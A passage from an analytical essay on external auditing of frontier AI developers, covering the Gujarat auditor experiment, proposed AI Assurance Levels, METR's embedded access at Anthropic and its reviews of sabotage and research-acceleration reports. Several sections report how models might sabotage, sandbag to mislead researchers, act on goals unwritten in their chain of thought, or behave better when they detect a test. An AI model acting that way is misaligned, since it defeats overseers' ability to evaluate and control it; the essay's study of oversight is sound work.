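An accurate finding may also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, filters and tools. If there is a 10% chance each week of a change big enough to invalidate a finding, the chance that the finding still holds after 13 weeks is 0.9¹³, or about 25%. An audit report should therefore list the conditions under which its conclusion holds, such as the model version and the safeguards in use. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or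 twice a year, and reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automatic monitoring would cover settings that can change at any time. Experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit, with measurements in three seasons. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

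But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit would have cost more at most of them, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

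- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A technical agency returned unannounced after 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

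Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the terms of the work rather than from a better choice of auditors.

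The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers also tested extra government inspections at some plants, which roughly doubled visits from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the experiment's funders, gives preliminary results. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers think this was because any penalty was still several steps away from the inspection.

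### How far Gujarat resembles AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. They also introduced the new rules together, so the experiment can't show which rule had the most effect.

Central payment would be the easiest rule to copy because it doesn't require many auditors. Random assignment is harder because it is of little use if only one or two organisations can do a particular audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many of their organisations specialise. Apollo Research, for example, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio for biological risks. AI companies have also discussed barring evaluators who are embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would further reduce the number available.

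Rechecks would have to be more frequent in a field as small as AI auditing. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year, visiting each three times. If it falsified 13 of its 45 visits and each had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that none of the 13 would be rechecked is about 5%. At the same rate, an AI auditor that does four audits a year and slants one of them would have an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck of that audit.

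Pollution is also easier to recheck than most claims about AI. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again. A second auditor can rerun a model's test or confirm that a filter was on, but could honestly disagree with a judgement that the overall risk is "low". Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a plant because of an audit. Most evaluators of AI companies report only to the company and the public, so even an honest audit may change less than the audits in Gujarat did.

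### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be three weeks of tests on one product or several years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit can support. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
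| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
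| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, computing records and decisions | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

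To see how the levels differ, suppose a company claims that it has no model stronger than those it has described.

**AAL-1.** The auditor would have to take the company's written word for this claim. At this level an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which is much weaker than finding that it can't. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

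At **AAL-2**, the auditor would compare samples of the company's training logs and computing records with its description, and interview staff about them. The auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that customers receive the model the auditor examined. These checks can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and policies that staff ignore. But if the company had trained a secret model on one of its 100 computer clusters, an auditor who examined ten at random would have a 10% chance of picking the right one. That chance could fall to zero if the company could influence which clusters the auditor examined.

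At **AAL-3**, the auditor would account for all large training runs and could look into any system or decision over several years. That would expose most concealment, including a large secret training run. A company could still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring equipment or conspiring with others. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

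At **AAL-4**, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to deceive them. Several independent teams would inspect buildings without warning, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think such audits may be necessary if the United States and China want to verify each other's safety standards. They say only AAL-4 can rule out deception serious enough to matter. Even then, the auditors could miss a method of evasion nobody had foreseen.

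In January, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if major investment began soon, and both dates were uncertain.

One obstacle is that an audit has to be complete. An employee could carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard with a tiny change to the code, and an auditor would have to show that nothing of the kind had happened. Because such acts take seconds, the monitoring can't have gaps. But the records that would reveal them are also the ones a rival or a spy would most like to steal. Companies could partly address this security risk now by vetting auditors and dividing the most sensitive information among them. Addressing the rest depends on cryptographic and hardware tools that don't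 yet work at the scale of frontier AI.

Auditors may also have to watch for deception by the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues thought in January that AI systems were at least a few months away from scheming well enough to undermine an audit. Those months have passed, so auditors can no longer rely on that estimate, although systems may still be unable to do it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

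METR's early work with AI companies consisted mostly of informal pilots. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk staff, and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days, saying assessors should have "editorial independence".

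Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened in some of the talks.

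NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October.

| Tier | What evaluators get | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Their findings without approval, with redactions they can publicly dispute |
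| 3 | Access similar to an employee's | Much the same as in tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

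These terms are much better than a short pre-launch test. By my reading, they exceed AAL-2 in some respects because METR has broad access to internal systems, but they fall short of AAL-3, which requires full access to the models. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

SecureBio, which is in tier 1, is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. That section covers the area where Anthropic had failed to notice that its filters were missing, so an independent opinion would be especially useful, but SecureBio can publish one only with Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Anthropic's work with Faculty is also at an early stage, and Anthropic has held talks with Hugging Face about a similar role.

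OpenAI's pledge had produced less by mid-October. UA.News still described OpenAI's embedded evaluators as a promise, while METR was already working inside Anthropic. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Readers would then know that something important was missing, but not whether the evaluators thought OpenAI had a good reason to remove it.

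### The White House Accord and a standards body

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is one page long and voluntary, and it has no rules for the reviews. A company could arguably satisfy this clause by hiring a friendly firm for a week, limiting the review to one product and keeping a veto over the report.

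Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms themselves. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the think tank RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to disclose their access, the time they had and any conflicts of interest, which is how the public learned about SecureBio's four days with Astra. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter demanding control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. But companies can refuse the terms of both the standard and the letter.

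Brundage and colleagues propose an independent standards body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to supervise financial auditors. The AI version would be a non-profit that could pay better salaries than a government agency. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and inspect audits, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat one with the same access. It could also fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep either from controlling it.

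Such a body would supply something like Gujarat's rechecks, but it wouldn't necessarily stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors. The American accounting reforms didn't stop this either. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the stock market regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress didn't adopt the idea.

Governments could also do the audits themselves, and the British and American AI institutes already run some tests. Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI, so they prefer private auditors under public supervision.

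### Objections and replies

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He still prefers six people to none, but he would treat their findings as results from a pilot program.

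A team of six can find common failures but will probably miss a rare one unless an employee tells it where to look. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident files and the team has time to read 60, chosen at random. If 50 of the files show a serious problem, the team has about a 96% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one file does, the chance is 6%.

The shortage of auditors won't end quickly. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who already have many of the skills, and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. They also warn that auditors may turn down the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits, and recommend limited legal protection for those who work in good faith.

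Critics also object that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this. Embedding evaluators in the companies may add social pressure. Chiodo expects evaluators who go to Friday staff drinks to find it harder to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

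Amodei answers part of this by saying that Anthropic may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. METR's right to dispute redactions makes that promise easier to enforce, since an unjustified redaction could embarrass Anthropic more than the finding would. Edwards still expects commercial and political motives to influence what the company removes. The comparison with bank examiners is also weak here, because a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas no American law requires Anthropic to let METR stay. Rotating the evaluators could reduce the social pressure, but there are few people to replace them.

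The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how to test these systems well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings tested. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In August researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. If models also do this with evaluators on company laptops, the evaluators may see better behaviour than customers do.

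Chiodo wants auditors to sample what models do when they don't seem to expect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples would reveal new problems before they cause harm. Even so, Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, considers evaluations some of the best available evidence about how safe AI models are. Mallen thinks evaluations have already provided fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

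Much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on the science of testing models. For example, an auditor could have discovered that the biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off in 2025 by checking the platforms' settings, without testing any model. But the auditor would have needed access to those platforms and a reason to look there.

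## What outside reviewers found inside the companies

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, each time with some access to non-public material. It has usually agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, and most of its objections have been to the evidence and arguments behind that conclusion. In early 2026, METR also examined AI agents at four companies.

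### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could begin, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself onto computers outside the company. Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was very low: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

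METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material Anthropic shared, which included the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its conclusion that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its verdict to depend on. It then asked for more detail on several points, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

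METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim about reliability and mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was that a model might not need to hide its reasoning, because it could act on bad goals without writing them down in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, a reason that becomes weaker as models improve.

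METR also disputed some of the supporting arguments. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the company would then give it less work and fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that such a model might do so anyway, to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic had also cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked as a sign of its limits. METR considered this barely any evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick.

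Anthropic improved its report in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. The published review therefore gives readers less information about the quality of Anthropic's first version.

The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how those models differ, and the state of some internal research. METR thought they struck a reasonable balance, and said that only the details about differences between models affected its assessment. But METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Those answers matter more than most of the redacted passages, because METR chose the questions for their importance to its verdict. A company trying to game the review could have given false answers, and METR would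 have had few ways to detect them.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic published another sabotage report, this one on Claude Opus 4.6, and again gave METR the unredacted text and other material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

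METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If Opus 4.6 behaved better when it noticed a test, Anthropic's alignment tests would make it look safer than it was. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more like it.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about that model, but nobody has such a record when deciding whether to release a model, and there is never one for a model that stays inside the company.

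Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and told readers to rely on its review of the first. The first version shows what Anthropic was prepared to publish before hearing the criticism.

In May, METR reviewed a different claim about the same model. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also cited its earlier research on how poorly people judge how much AI helps them.

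Anthropic's reasoning had a larger gap because it concentrated on full automation. A model could also contribute to a catastrophe by greatly speeding up research that people still directed. A survey could correctly show that a model can't replace a researcher even while the model is making the company's research much faster.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field. So METR judged that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but that Anthropic hadn't shown it. The second judgement is more relevant to later models, because a company that reached the right answer from poor evidence could reach a wrong one next time.

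METR acknowledged in its updated review that it had also seen some non-public evidence through other work with Anthropic. Using evidence from other projects helps an evaluator notice what a report leaves out, but it makes the review harder for others to repeat.

### Four companies in one report

A review of a company's report normally starts from the questions the company chose to answer. In late 2025, METR planned a different kind of assessment that would examine each developer as a whole instead of one model at a time, then combine the results into a public overview of the industry.

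The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published on 19 May 2026, was the pilot for this plan. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know how likely the companies' own AI agents were to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or control.

The companies let METR test their internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how they control their agents. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR divided its six main findings into means, motive and opportunity. A model that has the skills to cause harm but no reason to try calls for different precautions from one that seems inclined to misbehave but couldn't do much harm.

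METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what non-public evidence to approve for the public report. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because readers then know that the public report contains most of what mattered to METR.

Relying on the companies' consent is still a weakness, since all four could refuse to take part again. Companies that expected to do badly could also decline from the start, so the four may not be typical.

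### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, was much more detailed. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow the improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people.

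The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The material included:

- test scores for unreleased models
- the computing power Anthropic used in different kinds of training
- past gains in the efficiency of its algorithms, and which staff had contributed to its progress
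- how much code staff wrote, and how much the company spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys and documents about how much AI helped
- about 15 interviews with key staff

METR believed that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely knew more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at the company. But the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted.

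METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on judgement, and the measurements behind it varied a good deal.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's test index since October 2025, compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
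| The same comparison with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests into one number. Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

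The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it applies only to METR's main method of analysis. Other methods gave results as low as 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, which suggests that 1.9 is too high. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. A comparison that includes those rivals could then hide some of Anthropic's real improvement, so 1.4 may be too low.

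A small error in an earlier score could greatly change how much progress appears to have sped up. Suppose a company's index rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, so progress appears 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If the score at the end of the first year should have been 3 points higher, the true gains were 13 and 16 points, and progress was only about 1.2 times as fast.

The unreleased models also helped METR determine whether progress had become faster or had just jumped once. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three later models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. Including the newest internal models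 raised the estimate to 1.9 times, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. This increase is small compared with the margin of error, but the extra scores make a single jump much less plausible.

The index has other limits. It covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may be slower. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast.

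### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. Compute was the obvious explanation other than AI assistance, since developers usually get better models by using more of it. This is one of METR's most useful findings because outsiders don't have the records to check it.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it was very unsure of the figure. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said AI sped up their research mostly as an assistant and did little of it entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more.

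If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without that extra help. AI therefore made progress 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if the pace rose to 1.3, and about 2.1 times if it rose to 3. These figures are probably a little low, because Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI before October 2025.

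The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

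If staff really worked 12 times as fast, overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast, according to Ryan Greenblatt's formula. That is near the top of METR's range, so the polls are closer to METR's estimate than they first appear, though their figures are probably still too high.

Outsiders could roughly estimate how much coding agents had raised researchers' output without any special access. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa, writing for himself, used Anthropic's public statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

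Suppose that research output equals the square root of code multiplied by the square root of all other work. Eight times the code, with no change in other work, would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. If the new code were only half as useful per line, it would multiply output by √4, or 2. The gain depends heavily on the quality of the code, which the public figure doesn't measure.

Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. His figure also measures researchers' output, not overall progress. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed of staff makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. So in July, a reader with public data could have guessed that AI was helping Anthropic considerably, but would have had no good way to tell how much it had sped up overall progress.

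### The August report in two versions

On 5 November METR also published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)).

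METR had also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

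METR worked through the private figures and found that one leading indicator was 1.97, according to Brinsa. METR thought "roughly two" described this more informatively than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

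The public statement looks more like selective truth than lying. It agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to two, or that the company thought it might already have passed two. Noticing the omission required access to both versions. The omission is hard to justify as protection for trade secrets, because a rival would learn little from "just below two".

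It mattered because Anthropic had set its early-warning threshold close to a doubling. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. One of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development also applies only if it has a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, so the company has more freedom if its models fall just short of that.

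Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November. In a comment that thezvi reprints, she said the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Her comment was about the more recent assessment, so it doesn't contradict the review of the July models.

The review appeared 113 days after the date it assessed. Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4 in the meantime, so the review's finding of low risk did not cover the models Anthropic was using in November. thezvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report itself but had not done so when the report came out.

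### The dispute over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Under their agreement, METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, but couldn't publish it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for carrying out its safety framework, defended the decision the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase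 the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though he said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

McCandlish's argument is strong for details of training methods. If Anthropic has found a way to make its research much faster, other developers could copy it, and the public would gain little safety from knowing how it works. The argument is weaker for results. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could describe its more detailed estimates of acceleration. A rival can't copy a technique from those estimates, although it might work harder after learning how fast Anthropic was moving. But Anthropic had already let METR publish the main estimate of about two, so much of that harm had presumably been done.

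Anthropic also had mixed motives because of the timing. It was two weeks from selling shares to the public, and Dario Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. The headline might please investors and the details might alarm regulators, whether or not Anthropic's stated reason was sincere.

thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting if there would otherwise have been no report. He suggested that Congress obtain the full version by subpoena. That would let people with legal authority check METR's conclusions without giving every competitor the evidence, although a leak would defeat the purpose. Anthropic could achieve something similar voluntarily by letting a second group of vetted experts read the 100 pages and say whether they agreed with METR.

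McCandlish also promised a report by Anthropic "in the coming weeks" with its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing. The report would also cover where the company stood in relation to its safety framework and describe new safety and security measures. A clear statement about the threshold would be valuable because it would commit Anthropic to a position that METR and others could criticise. But if Anthropic withheld the same evidence from this report, outsiders would get a second opinion about the data and no help in checking either opinion.

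### What readers still take on trust

METR could say less publicly about the section of the August report where it had more access. For the section on misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had only Anthropic's internal version to work from, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. For the section on automated research, METR saw extensive company data but could publish much less about it. Readers of the misalignment review could follow most of the argument but not check the facts behind it. Readers of the automated research review could be more confident that METR had examined the facts, but they had to rely on its interpretation.

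METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Members of the METR team also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A careful summary would have lost little if the redacted evidence had all pointed clearly to a doubling, but because it was ambiguous, another competent team might have reached a different estimate.

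METR's incentives give some reason for confidence. It is funded by donations and says it can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It depends on the companies for access, but it still criticised Anthropic's August report. Its staff may worry about AI more than most people do, which could make them too ready to find acceleration. In this case, though, they had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Greenblatt, who is now on METR's staff, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Their finding is more convincing because the evidence changed their minds.

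Readers have to take METR's conclusion about future progress on trust more than its other conclusions. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but the public version doesn't include the analysis behind this. METR said its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. Anthropic had kept some topics out of the interviews and withheld some of the data METR asked for, so METR couldn't know whether more information would have changed its view again.

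## Cryptographic and hardware checks

METR's readers have to trust METR, which has to trust the records Anthropic gives it. For a few narrow claims, cryptography could make much of that trust unnecessary. A company can prove that it hasn't changed a file since publishing the file's fingerprint, and a prototype can prove that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Neither proof reveals the file or the model. Claims about the computing power used in a training run may become provable too. Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest Assurance Levels infeasible until tools like these mature.

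Someone has to be able to write the claim as a calculation. "This model gave this answer" qualifies, but "this model is safe" doesn't.

### Commitments, proofs and enclaves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one number in a model gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first. Publishing a model's fingerprint is called a hash commitment. A company that does this can't later pass off another model as the original, and outsiders can't work out the weights from the fingerprint. Hashing takes little computation, even for a very large model.

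A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. A friend says they are different. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 right answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

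Proofs about AI models also rely on checks that a dishonest company can't predict. The company encodes the model's calculation so that a single false step would cause errors in much of the record, which a few random spot checks would almost certainly detect. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that encrypts the data it works on and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. A company could load its model into an enclave, an evaluator could load secret test questions, and only the score would come out. Running a test this way is usually much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof because the chip does little more than the ordinary calculation.

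However, users of an enclave have to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it protects its encryption keys. Enclaves also offer limited protection against physical attack, and an AI company with its own data centre has prolonged, unsupervised access to the chips. If it extracted a signing key, it could sign false statements about programs it never ran. Current enclaves are also typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May.

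### From a test score to the released model

An evaluator and a company could combine commitments and proofs as follows:

1. The company publishes the fingerprint of its model.
2. The evaluator publishes a fingerprint of its questions and marking rules, so that it can't quietly change them after seeing the answers.
3. The evaluator sends the questions. The company runs the model and returns each answer with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it.
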